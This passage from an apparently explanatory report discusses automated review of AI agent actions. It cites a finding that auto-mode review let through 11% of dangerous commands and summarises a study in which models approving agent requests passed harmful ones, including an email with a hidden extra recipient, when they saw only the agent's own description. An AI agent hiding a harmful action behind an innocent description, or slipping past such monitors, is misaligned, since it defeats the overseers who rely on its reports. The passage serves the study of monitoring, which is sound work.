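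In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that automated review is better than constant prompts. He notes that the review still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

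A reviewing model also needs to see the real request. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers for 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. Sometimes the models saw only the agent's description, and sometimes they saw a card that ASU had built from the call:

| What the model saw | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
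| A card built from the call | 98% | 16% |

For the email with a hidden extra recipient, all 15 models approved the agent's description and all 15 refused the card.

Most of the needless refusals came from a flaw in the test material. The messages and files contained placeholder text, which the card displayed. The models cited the placeholder as the reason in 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless requests. Without those 88, they would have refused about 2% of harmless requests. The flaw doesn't explain the better results on harmful requests, because the models would still have refused 92% of them even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss.

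These results are not evidence of how often people would notice the same problems, because the models read every card in full and a tired person may not. In some cases, however, the agent described a harmful request and a harmless one in identical words, so no person or model could have distinguished them.

A classifier that reviews calls to generated tools has the same limit as a person. If it received only the user's message and the call to `update_contact`, allowing the phone number change would be reasonable. To detect the loss of the other fields, it would also need the API request and the current record.
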